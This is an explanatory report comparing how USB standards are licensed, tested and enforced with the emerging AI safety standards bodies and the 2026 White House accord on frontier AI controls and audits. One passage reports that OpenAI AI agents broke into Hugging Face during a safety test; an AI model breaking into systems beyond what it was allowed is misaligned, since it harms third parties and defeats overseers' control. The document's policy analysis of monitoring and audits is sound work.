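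Firm C signs too, but its dock has a faster transfer mode of C's own design alongside the standard one. The licence covers only the standard mode. If the faster mode also uses A's signalling step, A can demand its 50 cents or ask a court to stop the sales. If it doesn't, C needs no licence from A for that mode. C keeps its licence for the conforming parts, because the contract has no clause that ends it for a breach. C must also keep licensing its own Necessary Claims to the others.

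Firm D does not sign. It can read the specification to decide whether to build a dock, but if it builds and sells one, it does so without a patent licence and uses the text beyond what the copyright notice permits. A can ask for the full $1 million a year, and any Promoter with a relevant patent can ask for more. D can get the licence by signing within a year of its first sale. After that, it would need five Promoters to vote for an extension.

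D may still avoid any penalty, because a patent owner has to notice D's product, decide that it is worth suing over, and win in a country where the owner holds a patent and D makes or sells docks. D also keeps the right to charge everybody else for its own patents. The bargain therefore works best on established manufacturers, which have a lot to lose from a lawsuit and need other companies' patents.

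### What happened when Lotes asked for its licence

The promise to license proved hard to use in a dispute between two Taiwanese makers of USB connectors. Lotes and Hon Hai, Foxconn's parent company, had both signed the contributors and adopters agreements for USB 3.0. According to the Second Circuit's 2014 opinion, Lotes alleged that Hon Hai and Foxconn told Lotes's customers that the two companies held the only patent rights to USB 3.0 connectors and would sue anyone who didn't buy from Foxconn.

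Lotes asked for its free licence. In March 2011 it signed a confidentiality agreement so that talks could begin, and in April Hon Hai's lawyers replied that they were developing licensing agreements. Lotes says it then heard nothing more, despite repeated inquiries. In February 2012 Foxconn wrote to the forum's president and affirmed that it would license the necessary patents for free. It also offered to license the technology behind certain "optional features" on reasonable terms, but not for free. Five months later, a Foxconn company in China sued two Lotes subsidiaries there. It asked the courts to stop production of certain USB 3.0 connectors and to order the stock and specialised equipment destroyed.

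Lotes sued in New York in October 2012 and lost at each stage. The federal courts dismissed its competition claims because US competition law has limited reach over conduct abroad, so they never ruled on whether Hon Hai had broken its promise. Lotes then went to the New York state courts, where a judge ruled in September 2016 that Hon Hai had no duty to license technology that was optional and not necessary to USB 3.0, according to Morgan Lewis (2016), the law firm that represented Hon Hai. In October 2017 an appeal court rejected a further claim, holding that the threats to Lotes's customers were lawful because they rested on a Chinese ruling that Lotes had infringed (Commercial Division Blog, *Valid Threats of Patent Litigation Against Customers Not Tortious Interference*, 2017).

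In China, the dispute also depended on individual patent claims. Lotes argued that its rival had contributed an entire connector patent to the standard, including claim 4. The Jiangsu provincial patent office replied that Lotes's products fell within claims 1 and 4, and that the contributor agreement did not cover the features in claim 4. The courts dismissed Lotes's case against the office, according to Mondaq's *Jiangsu High Court Upholds Dismissal of Administrative Lawsuit Involving USB 3.0 Connector*.

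Lotes may have been wrong about the patent, but the case shows how much "royalty-free" depends on the word "necessary". The licence may leave out the very features that make customers choose one manufacturer's connector over another's. Lotes also had to argue the point itself, over five years and in two countries. The USB4 agreement likewise sends disputes to the New York courts and gives the forum no power to settle them.

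### How open is USB?

USB is very open in some respects. Anyone can download the specifications from USB-IF's Document Library, and the Promoters' patent licence must be non-discriminatory, so they can't refuse it to a competitor just because they dislike that competitor. This was a large part of what AMD and Nvidia wanted in their quarrel with Intel over the USB 3.0 host controller.

That quarrel also showed that the openness stopped at the host controller, which still has its own contract. Under the *xHCI Adopters Agreement*, Intel grants a company a royalty-free licence for the controller design on behalf of itself and the design's other contributors. The agreement takes effect only when Intel signs. The terms look much like those for USB4, but a chipset maker deals with one company, which is probably also its competitor.

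The Type-C connector and the power-delivery rules come under a separate contract, USB-IF's *USB 3.0 Adopters Agreement*, and older ports come under its *USB 2.0 Adopters Agreement*. A company has one year from its first sale to sign either one. A firm that makes a laptop with a USB4 port and a Type-C socket would want at least two of these contracts, and a third if it builds its own host controller. None of them is expensive, but a small manufacturer could easily miss one.

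Decision-making is much less open. Seven companies hold all the votes, and another company can't gain one by joining the forum, contributing engineers or shipping a hundred million devices. This arrangement hardly provides the balance that the US government expects of a voluntary consensus standard. The USB4 contract also gives an Adopter no way to challenge a specification it thinks is bad, so its remedy is to withdraw.

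The IEC adds a more formal vote, in which committees from many countries approve the text before it becomes an international standard, but they receive a finished document. The IEC edition of the Type-C specification, dated February 2026, reprints a text that the Promoters released in October 2024. The IEC also takes no position on who owns which patents, so a manufacturer that works from its edition still has to sign the adopters agreement to get a licence. The manufacturer also has to buy the IEC edition, although the forum offers the same specification for free.

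Companies that want to build USB products can do so, but most have little say in what the specification contains. For a connector, this has worked well enough. The Promoters gain from wide adoption, so they have good reason to listen to other manufacturers, and a firm that dislikes the specification can at least sell compatible goods. Consumers and the general public have no seat in the structure.

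### What the contract leaves out

The USB4 agreement does not oblige an Adopter to make a USB product. A company can sign it and carry on making its own connector. If the company does make a USB product, it does not have to submit the product to the forum or anyone else for testing, and it does not promise that the product is safe. A charger that follows the USB signalling rules but has poor insulation could still have a Compliant Portion, and its maker would keep the patent licence for that part.

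The trademark clause comes closest to imposing a duty to conform. An Adopter doesn't have to use the names "USB" and "USB4", but if it does, it may put them only on products in which every feature that could reasonably follow the specification does so. Firm C could therefore breach the clause if it sold its dock as a USB4 dock and a court decided that the faster mode could reasonably have followed the specification. C could avoid this by leaving the name off the box, but few customers would then know what the dock was for. Using the official logos requires a separate licence.

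The contract therefore pressures companies to conform mainly by withholding patent rights from products that don't. This is cheap to run because nobody has to inspect every product, and patent owners with money at stake have their own reasons to look for violations. But they look for products that use their inventions without paying, and have no particular reason to care whether a product is dangerous or badly made.

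The pressure also works best against a near-copy, which departs from the specification in some detail but still uses the patented technology. A company that departs further may avoid the patents altogether and need no licence. Even against a near-copy, the threat depends on somebody owning a patent the product can't avoid and being willing to sue.

It also weakens with time. Patents generally last 20 years from the date of filing, so any that covered the original 1996 design should have expired. A company that makes a basic USB mouse today faces little legal risk from them. It follows the specification anyway, so the mouse will work with its customers' computers.

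## How is USB compliance tested, and how well has it worked?

Since the adopters agreement doesn't require testing, USB-IF runs a separate programme for companies that want to use the certified USB logo. A company that never applies can still sell its product, which is probably how some seriously faulty cables reached buyers in 2015 and 2016.

### From vendor ID to logo

A small company that wants to sell a webcam with the USB logo first needs a vendor ID. USB-IF charges non-members US$6,000 for the ID and $3,500 for a two-year logo licence, while members get both free. Joining costs $5,000 in the first year, compared with $9,500 for a non-member, but after two years a member will have paid slightly more.

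The company then registers the webcam with the forum, describes its features and chooses an authorised laboratory that can test that kind of product. USB-IF's *Independent Test Labs* lists just over 20 laboratories, more than half of them in Taiwan and mainland China. The company and the laboratory agree on a price between themselves. Testing a single device usually takes one to two weeks, according to Microsoft.

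A laboratory that depends on manufacturers for its fees might be too lenient with them. The forum limits this risk by making the final decision itself. It reviews the laboratory's test data and tells the company whether the webcam has passed.

Members can instead attend a compliance workshop, which USB-IF holds about once a quarter, typically for five days at a hotel, with special test teams. Computer and peripheral makers also hold private sessions there to try out their products together. These sessions could be more useful to the webcam company than the certificate, since it may discover that its camera crashes a particular laptop before any customer does.

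USB-IF divides the tests for USB 2.0 products into three areas. Functional tests use a program called USB30CV, which sends a device the standard requests that every USB device must answer, then requests specific to its device class, such as video for a webcam. Electrical tests cover properties such as signal quality and the current the device draws. Interoperability tests check that the device works with other USB equipment. These tests do not establish that a mains charger's insulation will protect its owner from a shock, which is covered by electrical safety law.

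If the webcam passes, the forum adds it to the Integrators List, its register of certified products. The company can then use the logo if it has signed the logo licence. USB-IF promotes the logo to retail buyers and PC makers, so a small manufacturer may hope certification will help it get into shops.

If the company's next webcam has no "significant differences" from the tested one, the forum can list it without another test. A compliance review board, which reports to the forum's directors, settles doubtful cases. A brand that resells the webcam under its own name can also get a listing without retesting if the original maker confirms that the product is the same.

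These shortcuts save money, but they rely on the manufacturer's honesty. The forum leaves manufacturers responsible for ensuring that later production matches the tested sample, and a factory might switch to a cheaper part after the test. If an audit reveals such a change, the forum may require a new test, revoke the certificate or take legal action, but it is unclear how often audits happen.

The tests also lag behind the specifications. Some powered hubs that connect to the computer by USB-C can be tested only at the forum's own laboratory, which is open only to members, so non-members apparently can't get them certified.

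### Which steps are voluntary?

A company can refuse to take part in any of this, but some refusals cost it more than others.

| Step | Price for a non-member | What happens if the company skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor ID | US$6,000 | It has to borrow a number, perhaps from its chip supplier, or use one without permission |
| Testing | Whatever the laboratory charges | It can sell the product but can't use the certified logo |
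| Logo licence | US$3,500 for two years | It can't use the logo, even if the product has passed |

The webcam company would struggle without a vendor ID, because the computer reads it when a customer plugs the camera in. A simple cable has no such ID, so its maker can skip every step and the cable will still carry power and data.

USB-IF tells cable makers that a cable failing its tests "cannot be sold in the marketplace". The forum can presumably enforce this if the cable carries its logo, since it owns the trademark. But it has no obvious power to stop the maker from selling the same cable without the logo.

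### The faulty cables of 2015 and 2016

The first phones and laptops with USB-C ports went on sale in 2015. Benson Leung, an engineer at Google, began buying USB-C cables and adapters on Amazon and reviewing them there. Leswing (2015) reported in *Why Knockoff Gadget Cables Aren’t Worth It* that Leung had reviewed ten by early November and found seven severely lacking.

One dangerous fault affected cables with a USB-C plug at one end and an older rectangular plug at the other. Such a cable contains a resistor that indicates how much current a phone may draw. The specification requires a 56-kilohm resistor, which indicates an ordinary USB port. With a 10-kilohm resistor, which indicates that 3 amps are available, the phone may draw far more current than an old laptop or hub can safely supply. The buyer might not notice the fault, and might even be pleased that the phone charged quickly.

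Price was part of the problem. Apple charged $29 for its cable, while some that Leung tested cost as little as $8.99. Leswing pointed out that smaller vendors also had less incentive to get the details right. But other companies besides Apple and Google also made good cables, and Leung gave high marks to a $20 one from Belkin and a $19 one from the little-known company iOrange-E.

On 1 February 2016, Leung reviewed a three-metre cable from Surjtech in a post reprinted by Android Police (2016). He had used it to connect an Apple charger to his Chromebook Pixel laptop through a USB analyser. The manufacturer had swapped the power and ground wires, and the cable ruined the laptop and two analysers. According to TechSpot, it also contained a 10-kilohm resistor and lacked the wires it needed to reach its advertised speed.

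The Register's *Dodgy Type-C USB cable fried my laptop!* (2016) reported that Leung had found serious flaws in most of the cables on the market, and that one manufacturer had already apologised publicly. Leung chose which cables to buy, so his results can't show how common the faults were. Obscure sellers weren't the only source of faulty cables. BetaNews' *Amazon bans non-standard-compliant USB Type-C cables and adapters* (2016) reported that the cable supplied with the OnePlus 2, one of the few phones with USB-C at the time, was also out of specification.

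Leung had reviewed hundreds of cables by the end of March 2016, according to The Next Web's *Amazon bans low quality USB-C cables after Google engineer slammed shitty cables* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that Amazon then banned USB-C cables and adapters that don't comply with the forum's specifications.

The rule applied to merchants on Amazon's marketplace, according to the BBC's *Amazon tightens US rules over non-compliant USB-C cables* (2016). Ian Fogg, an analyst at the research firm IHS, told the BBC that bad cables had harmed relatively few people because few yet owned a USB-C device. Amazon had therefore acted fairly early, about five months after Leung's first reviews attracted press attention.

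But Amazon's rule, as worded, only required cables to meet the standard. It didn't require sellers to get them certified or show that anyone had tested them, so Amazon would still have needed customer complaints, its own checks or somebody like Leung to find the bad ones.

The ban didn't end the problem. Hackaday (2023) described manufacturers who still left out required resistors, and $2 power supplies that could destroy a phone or laptop. Hackaday was more forgiving of errors in USB Power Delivery, the protocol by which a charger and a device agree on a voltage, because that specification is 800 pages long.

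The USB specifications contain a possible remedy, authentication messages that would let a phone check whether a charger or cable is genuine before drawing full power. But in 2026 the forum was still developing its plan for testing those messages, and no laboratory could certify a product's use of them.

### Is there a measured rate of non-compliance?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many USB products on sale violate the USB specifications. The forum lists only products that pass its tests, so the list omits products that fail and products whose makers never apply. European authorities have tested many USB products, but they tested them against EU rules on safety and radio interference, not the USB specifications.

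Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, reported on an EU-wide campaign in 2019 that included USB chargers. PROSAFE's *JAHARP2020-3 Newsletter* (2023) gives results from a later campaign. The Hungarian National Authority for Trade and Consumer Protection's *Dangerous USB chargers recalled by consumer protection authority* covers tests announced in May 2025. The main source on USB hubs is EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022), the work of authorities in 14 countries.

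| Source | Products tested | Failed | Rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPS Economy | 38 chargers | 23 (61%) | Safety |
| EMC ADCO | 78 hubs | 41 (53%) | Interference and paperwork |
| PROSAFE | 120 chargers | 89 (74%) | Safety |
| National Authority for Trade and Consumer Protection | 101 chargers | 88 (87%) | Safety |

The charger figures probably make the market look worse than it is. PROSAFE warns that authorities were looking for unsafe products, so its sample doesn't represent the whole market. Some failures were also minor, such as missing markings. Even so, 71 of PROSAFE's 120 chargers failed a flammability test, and 31 had serious defects.

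The hub survey used something closer to a random sample, with hubs priced from €1.82 to €189.99. It found no link between price and compliance. Of the 78 hubs, 29 (37%) exceeded the limits on interference. Yet 90% of the hubs that inspectors checked for the CE mark carried it correctly. By applying this mark, a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules.

These were legal requirements, so making a rule compulsory evidently doesn't ensure that manufacturers follow it. Hubs with a correct declaration of conformity were more likely to meet the interference limits (84%, compared with 30% of those with a faulty one), perhaps because companies that take care over the declaration also take more care over the hub.

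The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) cites a study in which over 60% of device owners had at least once had trouble using a charger other than the one supplied. The Commission partly blames products that don't fully follow the USB specifications. But the study measured people's experience, so one bad charger could be enough to put its owner among the 60%.

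### Disputes over vendor IDs

The forum has been stricter about who may use a vendor ID than about whether products conform. In June 2009 Palm began selling a smartphone, the Pre, that could copy music from Apple's iTunes program by identifying itself as an iPod. Apple blocked the feature in July. Palm restored it a week later by making the phone report Apple's vendor ID too, and Apple blocked it again in September with iTunes 9.

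Palm complained to the forum that Apple was using its vendor ID to shut out a competitor's device. According to MacRumors' *USB Compliance Organization Sides With Apple in Palm Pre Syncing Dispute* (2009), Palm argued that the membership agreement existed to help USB devices work together. In a reply quoted in OSnews' *USB IF Sides with Apple Slaps Palm*, the forum found nothing improper in what Palm said Apple was doing, but said that Palm's own plan to use Apple's vendor ID appeared to violate forum policy. It gave Palm seven days to respond (Gruber, 2009).

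Two weeks after the ruling, Palm released an update that restored the feature again, according to Computerwoche's *Palm again hacks Apple's iTunes for Pre owners*. OSnews had predicted that Palm would face no real consequences for continuing, except perhaps losing the right to use the USB logo.

The forum was right that companies should not use each other's vendor ID numbers, because computers rely on them to decide how to treat a device. But Palm's customers also had a fair complaint, because two products with working USB connections could not exchange music, and the forum had no rule against that. Apple had far more power in the dispute than the forum did, since it could change iTunes whenever it liked.

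Small manufacturers had a different quarrel with the forum, over vendor IDs. Each vendor ID comes with 65,536 product IDs, one for each model, but a hobbyist who sells a few hundred gadgets may need only one product ID. In 2013 a small firm called Arachnid Labs proposed that a non-profit foundation buy a single vendor ID and give the product IDs away to makers of open-source hardware. VTM Group, which manages the forum, told the firm to "immediately cease and desist raising funds", according to Hackaday's *USB Implementers Forum says no to open source* (2013).

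This refusal is hard to justify on technical grounds, because a well-kept register would still have given each product a unique number. The forum may have wanted to protect its fees, or to keep one accountable company behind each vendor ID. It does tolerate some sharing. The chip maker NXP, for instance, offers free product IDs under its own vendor ID, subject to the forum's approval.

In 2015 a project called pid.codes obtained the rights to an unused vendor ID and, without approval, began giving its product IDs to open-source projects. Hackaday's *USB PIDs For All* described this as a legal game of chicken. The forum can stop recognizing an ID, but it can't remove it from devices that already use it.

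### Confusing names

Even a certified, accurately labelled product can disappoint a buyer who misunderstands the label. The forum's list of laboratories has separate test categories for USB 3.2 Gen 1x1, USB 3.2 Gen 2x1, USB 3.2 Gen 2x2, USB4v1 and USB4v2. The three kinds of USB 3.2 run at 5, 10 and 20 gigabits per second. The slowest was called USB 3.0 in 2008, then USB 3.1 Gen 1, and later USB 3.2 Gen 1. A shop could therefore advertise a product as "USB 3.2" even if it is no faster than one from 2008.

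USB-IF now strongly discourages companies from using the specification names on packaging and in advertisements, because inconsistent terms can mislead consumers. The advice is sensible, but the forum is asking manufacturers to clear up confusion that the specification names caused.

Cables are worse, because so many kinds have the same plug. Hackaday (2022) counted at least four data speeds, and separate categories for cables that carry up to 20 volts and up to 48 volts. A cable can meet the specification and still be the wrong one for a monitor or a powerful laptop. Some labels are also false. In *I tested 10 USB-C cables with a $45 tester* (2026), a technology journalist found that about a third misreported what they could do. Ten cables are too few to estimate a rate for the market, but buyers were evidently still getting bad cables a decade after Amazon's ban.

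### Who put pressure on manufacturers?

For devices such as mice and webcams, most of the pressure to comply with the standard comes from operating systems. If a mouse doesn't respond correctly to the standard requests, Windows won't recognise it, and the customer will probably return it the same day. So every computer repeats part of the forum's functional test at no charge. This check largely doesn't cover cables, since a cable with the wrong resistor can still connect a phone to a laptop.

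Retailers can stop selling a cable, as Amazon did, whether or not its maker belongs to the forum. Large buyers such as PC makers can also insist that their suppliers provide certified parts. The forum promotes its logo to PC makers, which suggests that it counts on this, but there is little public evidence of how often PC makers require certification. Large buyers don't always check, since OnePlus put its own name on an out-of-specification cable.

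Voluntary commitments only partly standardized phone charging in Europe. In 2009 the main phone makers agreed to adopt a common charger with a Micro-USB plug, but the agreement allowed adaptors, so Apple complied while keeping its own connector. Apple still used its Lightning connector on iPhones years after becoming one of the Promoters of USB. It switched them to USB-C in 2023, after the EU passed its common-charger law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022).

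The law now applies to laptops as well as phones. It requires a USB-C socket, and any device that needs more than 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery.

The legal requirement refers to European standards, not directly to the Promoters' specifications. The European standards body Cenelec adopted the IEC's versions of two USB specifications in October 2022, and the Commission then amended the directive to refer to the new editions, according to the amending regulation. Because the law cites particular editions, a later version doesn't become compulsory until the Commission updates the reference.

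Through these standards, the seven Promoters now have considerable influence over what European law requires, even though the authors disclaim all liability in the IEC edition.

The law also reached chargers and cables, the most troublesome products, last. The common-charger rules apply to the devices, while a separate regulation will require chargers and cables to meet the USB-C standards from 14 December 2028, according to the European Commission. That is nearly 13 years after the Surjtech cable destroyed Leung's laptop. National authorities will still have to find products that break the rules, and their record with chargers suggests this will take a lot of inspection.

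When a USB product fails, it usually annoys the person who bought it, who can return it and leave a bad review. Many standards lack this advantage. Buyer feedback works well for a mouse that won't move the pointer, but badly for a cable that seems fine for months and then damages a laptop, since the owner may never link the damage to the cable.

Voluntary testing helped careful manufacturers prove their products were good, and helped buyers who knew to look for the logo. But the makers of the worst cables had no reason to apply, so dangerous products stayed on sale. They came off Amazon only after an engineer with specialised equipment published his results and Amazon agreed to change its rules.

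## What shared safety standards are AI developers writing now?

AI developers have overlapping efforts, most of them unfinished, whereas the USB founders wrote one specification and set up one forum to support it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists eight standards groups that the company takes part in, and announces a new one, the Appia Foundation. Some of the eight deal with matters such as log-ins or the origin of images, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

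Five efforts bear more directly on safety.

| Effort | Founders | Who decides | Licence for the text | If a company doesn't comply | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member companies | Reports are free to read | No known penalty | Advice on test methods and processes |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and others | Not announced by OpenAI | "Open"; OpenAI gives no patent or copyright terms | Presumably fails an assessment | Mostly test-method |
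| MLCommons safety benchmark | Companies and academics | Members, through working groups | Some prompts public, most secret | Gets a low grade | Test-method |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Not announced | Undecided | Test-method and process, as planned |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six companies and the White House | Each company, for its own controls | No shared specification to license | No penalty | Process |

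### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, shortly after the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The promises included investing in cybersecurity, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities and publishing what models can and can't do. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024.

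The Frontier Model Forum is organised much like the USB-IF, since rivals founded it, fund it and decide what it does. It mostly publishes reports, on subjects such as how to test a model for biological risks, and gives its members a channel for warning each other about threats. The reports are closer to advice than to a specification, so two developers could both follow one and still produce results that can't be compared. The forum also has no licence or logo to withdraw from a member that ignores a report.

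Three of the four founders, all but Microsoft, are now planning SAFA, which suggests that they don't think the forum is enough.

### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found in 2026, is probably the closest to the USB Implementers Forum in legal form. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after software and standards shared by many companies, hosts it. According to OpenAI, Appia will write "open, modular specifications" that turn international standards and existing frameworks into criteria an assessor can check.

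An international standard might require "appropriate" human oversight of an AI system, and two assessors could easily disagree about what that means. An Appia specification might require them to check for a named person who can stop the system, a maximum time for doing so, and records of practice runs. If a model's developer had already passed such an assessment, a company building hospital software on the model could reuse the evidence. Yoo wants AI standards to do much the same job of making responsibilities clear along a chain of companies.

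In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say who votes on the specifications or which patent and copyright terms apply. The Linux Foundation usually runs specification projects through an affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation, which gives each project a ready-made legal structure and a list of such terms to choose from. A common choice is a royalty-free licence for the patent claims that nobody can avoid when following the specification. If Appia chose that option, its terms would be much like those of the USB adopters agreement.

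Patents would probably matter less than they do for USB, because few companies are likely to own patents on a list of audit questions. The copyright terms could matter more. USB's copyright licence doesn't let anyone publish an altered version of the text. If Appia's licence does, a company could delete the hardest criterion and say that it follows a standard based on Appia's. With a trademark, Appia could at least stop the company from using its name.

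Appia's specifications will mainly be test-method standards, which tell an assessor how to check whether a company meets a requirement set elsewhere. A company that fails may lose customers who care about the result, but Appia, as OpenAI describes it, cannot keep a model off the market.

OpenAI has also published a playbook on what outside evaluators should disclose about their tests. It covers the system they tested, the tools the system could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Evaluators could still choose different methods, so the playbook makes results easier to interpret but not directly comparable.

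### MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, is closer than the others to a finished test. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the answers on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. A chatbot earns the top grade if it gives unsafe answers to fewer than one prompt in a thousand. MLCommons keeps most of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

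No company has to reach a particular AILuminate grade, and a developer with a poor grade can keep selling its model, so AILuminate is a test-method standard. It mostly measures whether a chatbot responds badly to a bad request. The worries behind SAFA and the White House accord are more about what a highly capable model might do, such as breaking into a computer network that nobody asked it to enter.

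### SAFA's change of plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for the most advanced AI, according to a Chinese news item, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers, and it would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs costly computers and specialists who could earn a lot elsewhere.

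Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government involved. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The fullest account of what happened after the order was drafted is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

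This changed the plan a good deal. A government-backed regulator might have been able to bind Meta and Nvidia without their consent, but a private body can bind only the companies that join, unless someone else makes its approval a condition of doing business.

The companies also had a new reason to hurry. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code.

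According to 李, SAFA would work on testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.

The testing work could produce test-method standards, while the duty to report incidents would be a process standard. Auditor qualifications apply to auditors rather than developers, so they become a process standard only if developers must also hire a qualified auditor. Without that requirement, a body could certify many excellent auditors without any developer giving them useful access.

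The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already does some testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, and want to add more tests to its programme. It is unclear how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. The USB-IF faced a simpler version of this choice and left most testing to commercial laboratories, but kept the final decision for itself.

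The people under discussion for senior posts came from government, business and AI research, and included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. Christiano's expertise would clearly be useful, but his board seat would give outsiders a fair reason to ask how independent the advice was.

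### Who would SAFA cover?

Membership may be harder to settle than the tests. There is no precise definition of a "frontier" model, so SAFA would write benchmarks to decide which models need an evaluation. 李 reports that the planners don't expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

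Three companies would therefore have a large say in when the rules apply to their competitors. If they set the threshold low, small developers might have to pay for evaluations that only a large company can easily afford. If they set it high, a nearly equal open model could spread without any evaluation, and its developer could not recall the copies.

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he saw the dispute as being about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. AMD and Nvidia had a similar worry about Intel's control of the USB 3.0 host controller, but they wanted early access to a useful design. A small AI company may instead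 want to avoid SAFA's rules altogether, or to help write them before they apply.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more basic doubt, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. This concern is hard to dismiss because the forum already covered much the same subject and included three of the same companies.

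The companies don't seem to have announced SAFA's launch, members or rules by early December 2026. But the government's position had become somewhat friendlier. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Companies don't normally need an official's permission to write a voluntary standard, so the permission may mean some form of official recognition. It is also unclear whether that organisation would be SAFA or a different one with more members.

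### The Joint Commitment

A separate agreement moved faster. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary accord at the White House. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

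Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Both executives had opposed a government-backed regulator before they helped lead the design of this voluntary alternative.

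The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them in this order:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
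2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These are all process standards. They require people to watch, check and report, but they don't specify how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, or how much is too much. A company could have all four layers and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous, provided the board committee had received the report and decided the problem was under control.

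The arrangement resembles how a large company oversees its accounts, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee over both. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. The accord creates no such rules for AI, although its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models, did not, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Microsoft was a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, so a company that joins one of these efforts evidently won't always join the next.

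The accord sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility that the steps will become law later, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The news agency noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. That makes the accord less of an achievement, but it may still have some value if it brings the slower companies up to the level of the more careful ones. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

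### The deadlines agreed in December

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

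The task force is planning an incident-reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". SAFA also plans rules on incident reports, so the two projects could produce different forms for the same event. If the government's system comes first, the companies may adopt its format, and SAFA would not need to write its own.

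On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for four goals that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls central to a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
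|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

The dates improve on the September text because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for completing an audit. Four weeks is also a short time for a frontier developer to find an auditor, so some will probably name an evaluator they already work with.

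The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would presumably use. The auditor could spend January helping to improve those standards, which might be useful, but it would then be checking rules it had helped write.

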